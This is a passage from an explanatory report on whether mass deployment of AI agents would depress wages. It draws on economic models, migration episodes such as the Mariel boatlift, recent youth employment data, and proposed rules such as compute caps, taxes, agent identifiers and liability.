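$$Y = K + \sqrt{KL}.$$

If nobody works, output is still $K$, but the wage is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{K/L}$, which grows with capital. If capital per worker goes from 1 to 100, the wage rises tenfold, while workers' share of income falls from 25 percent to less than 5 percent. Workers get this raise only if they contribute something different from what machines contribute, so a bookkeeper competing with a machine that does exactly the same work doesn't benefit.

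For the next few years, partial automation is the more realistic case. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that most people will end up managing teams of agents rather than losing their jobs, because somebody has to take legal responsibility and because many jobs combine thinking with physical presence. A doctor, for example, diagnoses patients but also examines and comforts them. The article dates from before agents could do long tasks reliably, and its argument applies much less to jobs with little physical work, such as that of a translator who never meets clients.

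### Land, energy and the price of food

Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it, although their share of total income would shrink towards zero. If a cross-section of workers moved to a region without AI and carried on as they used to, they would produce as much as before, so an efficient economy would employ them elsewhere only if their work there were worth at least that much. The result applies to workers' total earnings, and people in a particular trade could still earn far less.

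This result differs from the 55 percent wage cut caused by a tenfold rise in labour because the two models rest on different assumptions about what is scarce. Restrepo assumes that only computing power and human skill limit output. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the workers who left would also need their share of the buildings and machines, which agents elsewhere would have made much more expensive to rent.

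Investors can build more factories, but they can't build more land, and Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence depends on resources of this kind. Suppose that land, $T$, receives 10 percent of income:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.6}T^{0.1}.$$

If labour and capital both grow $n$-fold, the wage falls to $n^{-0.1}$ times its old level. It falls by 21 percent when they grow tenfold and by half when they grow a thousandfold. A 26 percent improvement in technology would make up for each tenfold increase. So limited land by itself holds wages down only weakly at first, and Barnett agrees that AI-driven innovation might keep wages up for many years.

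Barnett doesn't think innovation can go on forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding agents lowers wages even if capital grows with them. In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to live on, because the population shrank when they did. Agents need electricity rather than food, and they might bid for the land used to grow food. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

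He says himself that these odds are a guess. The formula suggests that land alone is unlikely to cause such a collapse within 20 years, so most of the one-in-three chance has to come from agents multiplying faster than other capital. Korinek and Suh do find that scarce resources can make wages fall sooner. When they add to their business-as-usual scenario a mineral whose owners receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. The mineral makes new investment less profitable, so capital grows more slowly while automation continues at the same pace.

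### Who would buy so much work?

All these economic models assume that somebody will use the agents. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the computing power shipped through 2027 ran agents for customers at 2026 prices, those customers would pay $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. That is $26,000 to $53,000 a year for each of America's roughly 100 million knowledge workers, though customers in other countries would pay some of it. Dividing the revenue by the hours these agents would work gives a price of $9 to $92 an hour, depending on which ends of the revenue and hours ranges are paired. At the upper end, an hour of a frontier agent's time costs as much as an hour of a software engineer's. The agent may get more done in that hour, but the ceiling on skilled pay is not yet as low as the prices of the cheapest AI models suggest.

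In the Cobb-Douglas model with fixed capital, employers would buy about seven times as many hours of labour if its price halved, so they would spend 3.6 times as much on it. Real companies respond more slowly, because they have to reorganise before they can use a thousand new bookkeepers. Demand for bookkeeping is also limited. If supply grows faster than demand, the result is the glut that Li and Bye warn of.

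A glut of chips would hurt the companies that bought them, but it would not help the workers who compete with AI agents. The owner of an idle chip gains by renting it out for anything above its running cost. A GB300 draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a frontier agent that takes up a whole chip would use up to about 14 cents of electricity an hour, excluding cooling and the rest of the computer. Competition between owners could push the hourly price of an agent a long way towards that amount.

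Idle chips would also make the change more abrupt. Restrepo distinguishes a transition limited by computing power from one limited by software. When chips are scarce, companies automate a task gradually as capacity grows, and workers have time to move to other tasks. Companies with plenty of chips can automate a task as soon as a model learns to do it, and pay for that skill can drop at once.

### Falling wages and rising incomes

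In the example of a tenfold rise in labour, wages fall by 55 percent but total output rises to about 4.5 times its old level. Suppose that output was 100 to begin with and that there are now nine agents for every human worker:

| Who receives the income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 65 | 29 |
| Owners of buildings, machines and other capital | 35 | 156 |
| Owners of the agents, before paying for hardware | 0 | 261 |
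| Total | 100 | 447 |

If everyone owned an equal share of the capital and the agents, the average person would be much better off, even after paying for the hardware. But someone who lives entirely on wages would lose more than half their income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off, since people also earn income from investments. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this view. The arithmetic supports them on total income, but it can't show that most people will own enough of the capital and agents to be better off.

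Different groups would share the 261. If many companies offer similar agents, competition passes much of the gain to customers through lower prices. If chips are the scarce part, chip makers and data centre owners can charge more. NVIDIA earns relatively high margins on its chips, according to Epoch AI, so part of the income already goes to its shareholders. The gains would also cross borders. Most of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, and a bookkeeper in a country with hardly any could lose work to agents whose owners pay taxes elsewhere.

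Restrepo suggests that governments could tax the gains and pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share its earnings. Timing matters for either plan, because Hanson's result that income per person can rise quickly while wages fall depends on people keeping a constant share of all capital. Most people save from their wages, so those who own nothing when their pay collapses would have little to invest.

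## What do past surges of workers and recent job data show?

How much a surge of workers lowers pay depends on how quickly investment and spending catch up, which economists can't work out from theory alone. Mass migration provides some evidence, because it can add many competent people to a labour market within months. But migrants tend to choose places where pay is already good, which hides any fall in wages they cause. Economists therefore study surges that began for reasons unrelated to local jobs.

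### The Mariel boatlift

In 1980 Fidel Castro let Cubans leave by boat from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 crossed to Florida between May and September, and roughly half of them stayed in Miami, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Immigration and Jobs*. Those who stayed increased the city's labour force by 7 percent.

Card (1990), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa, which had no such influx. Miami's less-skilled workers did not fall behind those in the other cities, which suggests that the newcomers did not hurt them. Between 1979 and 1981, unemployment among Black workers rose from 8.3 to 9.6 percent in Miami and from 10.3 to 12.6 percent in the other cities. Card found virtually no effect on less-skilled workers' wages either, even among Cubans who had immigrated earlier.

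This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Cobb-Douglas formula predicts that 7 percent more labour would lower wages by only about 2 percent, even if nobody invested anything extra, and a survey of one city could easily miss a drop that small. Comparing a handful of cities can also show an effect where there was none. In 1994 another wave of Cubans set out for Florida, but the US government diverted most of them to its base at Guantánamo Bay. When the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger later applied Card's method to this boatlift, Black unemployment in Miami appeared to rise by about 6 percentage points relative to the comparison cities, even though hardly any of the migrants had reached the city.

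The Harvard economist George Borjas thought Card had looked at too broad a group. At least 60 percent of the newcomers had not finished high school, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They increased the number of workers without a diploma in Miami by about 20 percent. In a 2017 paper, Borjas looked only at non-Hispanic men without a high school diploma and found that their wages fell by 10 to 30 percent.

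Critics replied that such a narrow group leaves very few people to measure. Mother Jones puts the sample at 17 to 25 men a year. If we assume that individual wages typically differ from the average by about 50 percent, the average for 20 men has a margin of error of about 22 percent either way. Pooling several years narrows that margin. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt also pointed out that the survey began to reach more low-paid Black men at about the time of the boatlift, which could make average pay appear to fall even if nobody's pay had changed.

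Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov used a larger group and again found no effect on wages. Borjas objected in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2016) that they had counted 16- to 18-year-olds as dropouts when nearly all were still at school. He also objected that they had included Hispanic workers, at least a third of whom had immigrated during the 1980s.

The boatlift is good evidence against large losses for Miami's workers in general, but it can't rule out large losses for the workers most like the newcomers, which are the losses most relevant to the question of AI agents. If Borjas is right, a 20 percent increase in the number of one kind of worker can cut that group's pay by 10 percent or more.

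### Soviet immigrants in Israel

The Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on emigration as it collapsed, and immigration increased Israel's population by 12 percent between 1990 and 1994. Many of the immigrants were highly educated. About 57,000 engineers had arrived by the end of 1993, while Israel had about 30,000 before the influx.

Friedberg (2001), in *The Impact Of Mass Migration On The Israeli Labor Market*, found that pay grew much more slowly for native Israelis in occupations that took on more immigrants. That pattern alone doesn't prove that immigration slowed pay growth, because immigrants couldn't always choose their work and may have ended up in occupations where pay was already stagnating.

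Friedberg addressed this problem by using immigrants' jobs in the Soviet Union to predict how many of them would enter each Israeli occupation. A former engineer was more likely than a former nurse to become an engineer in Israel, but immigrants had not chosen their Soviet careers because of Israeli wages in the 1990s. When Friedberg compared pay using only the predicted numbers, the harm disappeared.

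In *Mass Migration to Israel and Natives' Employment Transitions*, Goldner and Paserman found much the same for job losses. Israelis were more likely to leave employment in parts of the labour market with more immigrants, but for men the link shrank substantially once the study accounted for how immigrants had sorted themselves into those parts.

Friedberg's method discards much of the variation in the data, so it could miss a moderate effect. Borjas and Joan Monras reanalysed the episode in 2017 and concluded that Israelis who competed directly with the immigrants did lose. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Cohen-Goldner and Paserman's *The Dynamic Impact of Immigration on Natives' Labor Market Outcomes* (2004) found that a 10 percent increase in the immigrant share lowered Israelis' wages by 1 to 3 percent at first, and that the effect faded after four to seven years.

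A delay of four to seven years is tolerable if newcomers stop arriving. But the capacity to run AI agents would grow about 450-fold in four years at its recent rate of 4.6-fold a year.

### Would the same things help with agents?

Migrants need homes, food and schools, so they create work as well as doing it. An agent doesn't need these things, but somebody eventually spends or invests the money it saves or earns. A shop that pays less for its bookkeeping, for example, can cut prices, hire a salesperson or pay its owner more. But the money goes to different people. A Cuban dishwasher in Miami spent most of his wages there, near the people he competed with. When an agent does the books for a shop in Lisbon, some of the money leaves the country, and very little of the rest may reach Lisbon's bookkeepers.

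Investment also followed the migrants. *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union* (Eckstein and Weiss, 2001) reports that capital per worker in Israel, adjusted for workers' skills, stayed almost constant. In the Cobb-Douglas model, wages recover because capital grows along with the workforce. A new office in Tel Aviv made both Israelis and immigrants more productive. Investors are putting money into agents too, but much of it buys chips, which add more agents.

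Card attributed Miami's quick recovery largely to the city's two decades of experience taking in large waves of immigrants. Employers there may also have changed how they worked. In *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?*, Lewis (2008) tested whether Miami had shifted towards industries that use less-skilled labour, and whether its employers had been slower to adopt technology that favours skilled workers. The second explanation fitted better, because people in Miami used computers at work less than people in similar cities did. Companies will also adapt to plentiful agents, but those that reorganise around agents may have less use for people.

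Workers can also leave a crowded city or decide not to move there. Agents compete in every city at once, so a bookkeeper who wants to avoid them has to change occupation, which usually takes longer than moving to another city.

The language barrier also protected Israeli workers. Many Soviet engineers started out in unskilled jobs and needed years to learn Hebrew and find work that used their training. Gaps in what today's agents can do protect human workers in a similar way. But each immigrant had to learn Hebrew separately, while a better model can close a gap for every copy on the day it is released.

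### How large is the surge by comparison?

The next table compares the two migrations with Li and Bye's estimates for chips shipped from 2025 through 2027, assuming that a fifth of the computing power serves customers. It uses a world labour force of about 3.7 billion people and converts agents into full-time equivalents based only on hours worked.

| Surge | Addition | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
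| Mariel, all workers in Miami | 7 percent | 5 months |
| Mariel, workers without a high school diploma | About 20 percent | 5 months |
| Soviet immigrants, population of Israel | 12 percent | 5 years |
| Agents on the most capable models, world | 0.8 to 4 percent | 3 years |
| Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, world | 43 percent | 3 years |

Measured this way, the frontier agents of 2027 are a smaller addition than either migration. But because agents can do only computer work, they would add far more than 4 percent to some occupations, just as the boatlift increased the number of dropouts in Miami's workforce by a far larger percentage than the workforce as a whole.

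The bigger difference is that the boatlift ended after five months, while AI capacity could keep growing. If it kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the 0.8 to 4 percent would become 16 to 82 percent by the end of 2029. Neither the Miami nor the Israeli evidence covers additions that large. The two episodes suggest that labour markets can absorb the first few percent without much damage, so stable job figures in 2027 would be weak evidence about 2030.

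### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Studies of AI itself mostly compare occupations. Researchers call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do or help with many of its tasks, as in programming and customer service.

The best American data come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP records up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the whole economy. US employment has grown by about 6 percent since late 2022, and employment in occupations exposed to AI grew too, as GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) reports. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

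A gap of 19 percent can arise even if none of these young people are out of work. Suppose that exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten move from the exposed occupations to the others. Exposed occupations then employ 90 and the others 110, a gap of 18 percent, although nobody is unemployed. The gap can still reflect harm, because the ten may have settled for worse jobs.

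Companies might also have cut young staff for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) partly addressed this in an earlier version of their paper, which reported a 16 percent gap, by controlling for shocks to individual firms. A shock that hits everyone at a company can't explain why its young staff in exposed jobs do worse than its other young staff. The gap also remained when they left out technology companies.

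Another explanation is remote work. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home makes companies less keen to hire young people, who are harder to train at a distance. Many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap in jobs that people can't do remotely, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it. They found that the losses fell mainly in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it. We would expect this pattern if AI were a cause, but companies weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

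### Hiring in France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, examined hiring in France across more than 1,500 occupations. Since late 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

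Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that companies that use AI intensively employ about as many people as one would otherwise expect. If fewer people leave, a company has fewer places to fill, so hiring can fall without any loss of jobs. This is still bad for people looking for a first job, but it is hard to tell whether hiring fell because AI replaced new recruits or because existing staff stayed in their jobs in an uncertain economy.

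The Canadian studies give the strongest reason to doubt that AI explains most of the trouble. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. The study couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (MoneySense, November 2026) describes a later Statistics Canada study that reached a similar conclusion.

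According to *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026), unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 was above 20 percent by mid-2026, and weak hiring accounted for more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment. But teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where language models can do little of the job. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* points out that Canadian businesses have been hiring less regardless of their exposure to AI.

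Some Canadian evidence does point towards AI. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019 it has become harder for unemployed people to find work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, while workers lose or leave their jobs at similar rates in both. This resembles the French pattern, but part of the change came before ChatGPT.

Hiring fewer people is gentler than layoffs, but it limits how fast a company can shrink. If 15 percent of a company's staff leave each year (an invented rate), it can cut its workforce by about 28 percent in two years by not replacing them. Over the same two years, capacity to run agents would grow about 21-fold at its recent pace. A company that wanted to replace people that quickly would have to lay them off.

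### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit, estimated how many white-collar jobs the United States would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there would be about 33.4 million, compared with the actual 31.9 million. The size of this shortfall depends on the guess that the earlier growth would have continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

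The 1.5 million figure, unlike the observed fall of 700,000, depends on the assumed trend. The gap would vanish if white-collar growth had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons other than AI. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) also reports that white-collar industries began to shed jobs long before the recent advances in AI, while their output kept growing. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US exists to help workers adapt to AI and counts Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among its partners. This gives the group a reason to take the threat seriously.

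Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count relies on what companies choose to announce. Some blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, as the French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes, which inflates the count. It also misses companies that stop hiring without announcing it.

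Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Agents need data centres roughly as migrants need housing, so this is direct evidence that agents create some work for people. But a new job for an electrician in Texas doesn't help a graphic designer in Chicago who loses hers, and the extra construction work lasts only while companies keep building at this pace.

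In Epoch AI's survey, one in five employed Americans said AI does work they once gave to others. This result comes closest to showing agents taking over work from people, but it doesn't show how much work moved or what happened to the people who used to do it. If each of those workers gave AI one hour a week of work that someone else used to do, that would be only about 0.5 percent of all working hours.

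### Too few agents for a test

There are too few agents so far to show whether numbers alone can lower pay, and they aren't yet competent enough for most jobs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI's hardware could match 7 million workers in 2025, or about 0.2 percent of the world's labour force. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with capital fixed, adding that many workers would lower wages by less than 0.1 percent, and adding ten times as many would lower them by about 0.7 percent. Both people who think numbers alone can lower pay and people who doubt it should therefore expect a healthy labour market in 2026.

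The gap for young workers looks more like a preview, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the number of AIs running or their ability, because both have increased greatly since 2022. A company that stopped hiring junior programmers may have done so because AI learned to program or because it became cheap enough to use all day.

Pay could help tell these apart. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mostly adjusted by changing how many people they employed, not what they paid. The predicted fall in wages has yet to appear, but it could still come, since employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and tend to respond to cheaper alternatives by hiring fewer people first. A good test would be a large price cut for a model that companies already use, with no improvement in what it can do. If numbers matter in the way the theory predicts,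 pay for new recruits should then fall in the jobs that model can do, compared with pay in jobs it can't.

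## What rules would limit or track the number of agents, and would they work?

Governments may not want to wait for clear wage data before acting, because the capacity to run agents could grow several-fold while economists collect it. They could cap the number of agents, make agents more expensive to run, or track who runs them and make those people pay for any harm. Most such proposals have another main purpose, such as preventing superintelligence, and would limit numbers only as a side effect.

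### Caps on computing power

Aguirre proposes two caps. Training a model could use at most $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, and a running AI system could perform at most $10^{20}$ a second. Both are starting values that governments could adjust.

The cap on running speed limits the number of agents because every session uses some of it, but people can run any number of copies of a model that stays under the training cap. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 100 of NVIDIA's B200 chips perform $10^{18}$ operations a second, so $10^{20}$ operations a second takes about 10,000 chips. The table assumes that each B200 runs as many agents as the slightly newer GB300, which runs 57.5 on DeepSeek V4 Pro by NVIDIA's figures and roughly one to five on a frontier model.

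| Threshold in Aguirre's scheme | Operations a second | B200 chips | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Frontier agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report their computing | $10^{18}$ | 100 | 5,750 | 100 to 500 |
| Small systems can escape the strictest liability (highest possible level) | $10^{19}$ | 1,000 | 57,500 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Cap | $10^{20}$ | 10,000 | 575,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 |

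But the cap applies to each AI system separately. The chips shipped through 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents, and all of them would comply if their owners divided them into about 3,300 unconnected systems.

A lot therefore depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre would trace every computation that could have changed a given output, including the work of other models, back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input. By that test, agents that pass each other work count as one system, but two bookkeeping sessions that never exchange information don't. It seems sensible to limit such connected groups, because agents in contact can cause harms that isolated ones can't. But the cap is far too high to have limited the one large case on record. Even if each of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in July 2026 had needed a whole chip, the group would have used only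 about an eighth of the cap.

Aguirre describes hardware that a government could use to cap the total number of agents. A chip would run a licensed amount of work and then stop until a "governor", such as the chip's seller or a regulator, sent it new permission. If the licence counted tokens, an agent producing 30 a second would use about 2.6 million a day, so a national allowance of 2.6 trillion a day would support a million agents running continuously. The chips could also show where they are. If a chip returns a signed message within $t$ seconds, it is at most $ct/2$ from the sender, where $c$ is the speed of light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

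Aguirre thinks the scheme is practical because only a handful of companies make the chips and the machines that produce them, and because phones already have similar security features. Aguirre concedes that people would object on privacy grounds, and that at the national level the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation.

A fixed cap on operations per second also allows more agents over time, because capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. By Li's figures, the number of agents each operation per second could support rose about 77 percent in the year to mid-2026. Five years at that rate would multiply the permitted number by 17. Better software would increase it further. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for agents, the cap would have to fall about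 a hundredfold in five years to keep its effect. The law would also have to specify the precision of the arithmetic, since a B200 does about four times as many operations a second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The biggest drawback of a working cap is that agents would do less useful work. Based on Li and Bye's revenue estimate of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, halving the number of agents would mean customers lose work they valued at about $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion a year or more, if the demand exists. The cap would also treat an agent that checks X-rays the same as one that files 50 objections to a tax bill.

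### Quotas and the right to copy

A quota on how many agents each person or firm may run does little to limit the total, though it sounds fairer than a cap on computing power. A quota of five agents for each of the 342 million people in the United States would restrain only heavy users. It would still allow 1.7 billion agents in the country, nearly as many as the chips shipped through 2027 could support on the cheap open model.

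Tradable permits, like those many governments use for carbon emissions, would limit the number of agents. The government would issue a set number of permits and let deployers buy and sell them, so that they went to whoever valued an agent most. But if each permit covered one session, deployers would have a reason to run each session as fast as possible. A bookkeeping firm with 10,000 sessions might replace them with 2,000 that work five times as fast, and send out just as much paperwork. Permits for tokens or for particular actions would be harder to get around.

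The strongest case for regulating copies concerns agents that have minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively argue that a society with such minds would have to regulate their reproduction to keep both equal voting and a universal safety net. Suppose the safety net is a fixed fund on which every mind, human or digital, has an equal claim. If nearly all the minds are digital and their number doubles every five to six months, as the capacity to run agents recently has, each mind's share halves in the same period. In an earlier essay on digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom wrote that such population growth would make claims for support "effectively insatiable".

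Bostrom and Shulman also worry about how the copied minds would be treated. Parents usually care what happens to their children, but a company that makes copies for profit may not. Copying an unusually compliant mind could produce an enormous exploited underclass, even if every member had agreed to the work. Someone would have to check for such exploitation inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that could read everything on a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of the rest.

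Robin Hanson, who opposed a ban on copying uploads in 1994, writes in *dont enslave digital minds*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that strong control of digital minds looks a lot like slavery to him. He also criticises people who want to limit every kind of reproduction to avoid strong selection pressures. He thinks they are accepting cultural drift, whatever harm it does, and expecting governments to manage it. Bostrom and Shulman instead fear that without regulation, the values of governments and voters would give way to whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run.

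Neither side's main argument applies to agents without interests. If a bookkeeping session wants nothing, it has no claim on a safety net, and limiting the number of copies doesn't enslave anyone. The case for quotas on such agents has to rest on the burden the agents place on courts and police and on their effect on wages.

### Taxes

A tax leaves the number of agents to the market but makes each one more expensive. In 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios that governments might take about 3 percent of what AI companies earn when people use their models. Under Li and Bye's revenue estimate, that would raise $78 billion to $159 billion a year, or roughly $230 to $465 per American. Aguirre suggests that a government could invest part of this money in a fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends to the public.

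A 3 percent tax, though, would hardly affect the number of agents. The price of reaching a fixed score on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year, and at that rate prices fall 3 percent in about four days. Even a tax that doubled the price would only delay deployers by about three months.

A fixed tax on each hour that a chip runs would not shrink as prices fell, but it would push deployers who wanted to save tax toward larger numbers of cheaper agents. At $1 per chip-hour, the tax on an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro would be less than 2 cents an hour, because the agent shares its chip with 56 others. The tax on a frontier agent would be between 20 cents and a dollar an hour.

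Taxes would also do little to protect public offices from large numbers of agent-written submissions. If an agent costs $9 an hour and writes 30 tokens a second, a 5,000-token complaint takes under three minutes and costs about 42 cents. A tax that doubled that cost would deter almost nobody.

Economists disagree about whether to tax automation. When Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots in 2017, the former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers asked why anyone would single out robots from other labour-saving technologies. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated that, after its 2017 tax reform, the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent and software and equipment at about 5 percent. If so, companies already have a reason to replace people with agents even when the agents are no cheaper before tax, and a modest tax on agents would remove that distortion.

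In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when a regulator is unsure what it will cost people to cut back, a limit on quantity works better than a tax if harm rises steeply with each extra unit, and worse if it rises gently. Harm rises steeply when agents overload queues or police forces, because even a small excess over capacity makes a backlog grow without end. A tax set slightly too low would then do serious harm, so a limit is the better choice. A tax makes more sense for dealing with the effect on wages, since each extra million agents lowers them a little.

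### Identifiers and registries

Nobody can enforce a quota or collect a fine without knowing who runs which agents. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier that other parties could look up. It might link to the system's safety certificates, a record of past incidents, and someone to contact if the agent malfunctions. A bank could then refuse payments from agents without an identifier. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most useful where agents can do a lot, such as moving money or contacting people.

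Instances come and go far too quickly to be recorded in a central registry, as land is. If 1.9 billion sessions were running at any one time and each lasted an hour, the registry would have to record about 46 billion new ones every day. Websites solve a similar problem with certificates, which a browser can check without consulting a central list of every page. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and another group of colleagues compare the systems that agents need with the security protocols of the web. They propose ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company and to reverse those actions, so that a bank might undo an agent's payments after discovering a fault.

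Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human ones, such as lawyers and brokers. The law has long used incentives, monitoring and punishment to govern people who know more than their clients and have some freedom in how they serve them. Kolt thinks these methods may work badly on agents that act very fast, in large numbers, and for reasons that people can't easily follow. Kolt therefore wants new ways to make agents visible and settle who is liable for them.

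Identifiers would not reduce the number of agents, but they would let every other institution see how many it was dealing with and who was behind them. They could also let governments and companies track what people do through their agents. But identifiers work only if somebody insists on them. For example, fewer than half of calls on American phone lines carry the top grade of caller authentication, years after it became compulsory for large companies.

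### Liability and insurance

Making deployers pay for harm has a great advantage over a quota because the amount they owe grows with the number of agents, and nobody has to choose a limit in advance. A deployer with a thousand times as many agents can expect about a thousand times as many claims.

Suppose that an agent is worth $v$ a year to its deployer, costs $c$ to run, and causes harm of $d$ with probability $r$. A deployer who must pay for all the harm will start another agent only if

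$$v > c + rd.$$

If $r$ is one in 10,000 and $d$ is $50,000 (invented figures), the last term is $5 a year. A frontier agent at $9 an hour costs almost $79,000 a year to run non-stop, so liability would hardly change the number of agents. That is the right result if an extra agent does only $5 of harm a year, but the formula includes only harm that somebody can sue for. Nobody can sue one agent among many for lengthening the queue at a public office, and lower wages don't give anyone a legal claim.

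Aguirre wants strict and joint liability for the most dangerous systems. Developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful, and a victim could recover the full amount from any company involved, leaving the companies to divide the cost. But developers could return to ordinary liability, under which the victim must usually prove fault, by showing that a system is weak (roughly, below human expert level), narrow or passive. Human-level agents would often qualify, so strict liability would often not cover the agents that the argument from numbers is about.

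Some deployers also couldn't pay damages. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would make sure victims were compensated, and an insurer that charged per agent would need a reliable count. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect what they covered.

The difficulty for insurers is that many agents could fail at once. With the invented figures above, insuring a million agents costs $5 million a year. If the agents fail independently, an insurer pays out close to that amount every year. If they share a fault that makes them all fail once in 10,000 years, the average annual payout is the same, but the insurer owes $50 billion in the year it happens. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used agents, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.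 American nuclear power faces a similar problem. Each reactor's owner buys private cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all the owners contribute. AI developers could run a similar pool, perhaps with larger contributions from those whose models had the most copies running.

### Markets with brakes

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, accepts that there will be very many agents and tries to design the markets where they trade, which it calls sandbox economies. A sandbox's "permeability" is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. A completely sealed sandbox could not cause a bank run, but it would also be useless. The paper calls for designers to put guardrails in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person could react to one.

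One of their suggestions avoids the problem of counting agents. Each user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for scarce things such as computing time or delivery slots. Someone who ran a thousand agents would have no more to spend than someone who ran one. This works only if users can't get a second allowance under another name.

Tomašev and other colleagues extend the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents that trade skills, in which case testing each agent individually would miss it. Their proposed defences include reputations, audits, and circuit breakers that stop trading when activity looks dangerous.

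Brakes of this kind address correlated failure better than any of the other proposals, because they act on what many agents do together. But they work only if agents use a market that has such brakes. If an unregulated market is faster or cheaper, deployers will send their agents there, unless the banks and other firms that connect it to the ordinary economy refuse to deal with it.

### What governments have adopted

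Several laws now apply to the developers of powerful models, but they mostly measure a model's size by the computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and requires their developers to report serious safety incidents. A 2023 US executive order also required owners to report any computing cluster that could perform $10^{20}$ operations a second, the same figure Aguirre uses, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

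None of these rules depends on the number of agents. The AI Act comes closest, because the European Commission can consider how many people use a smaller model when deciding whether that model also poses a systemic risk. The Commission presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access, but a bookkeeping firm with 10,000 sessions would count as one business.

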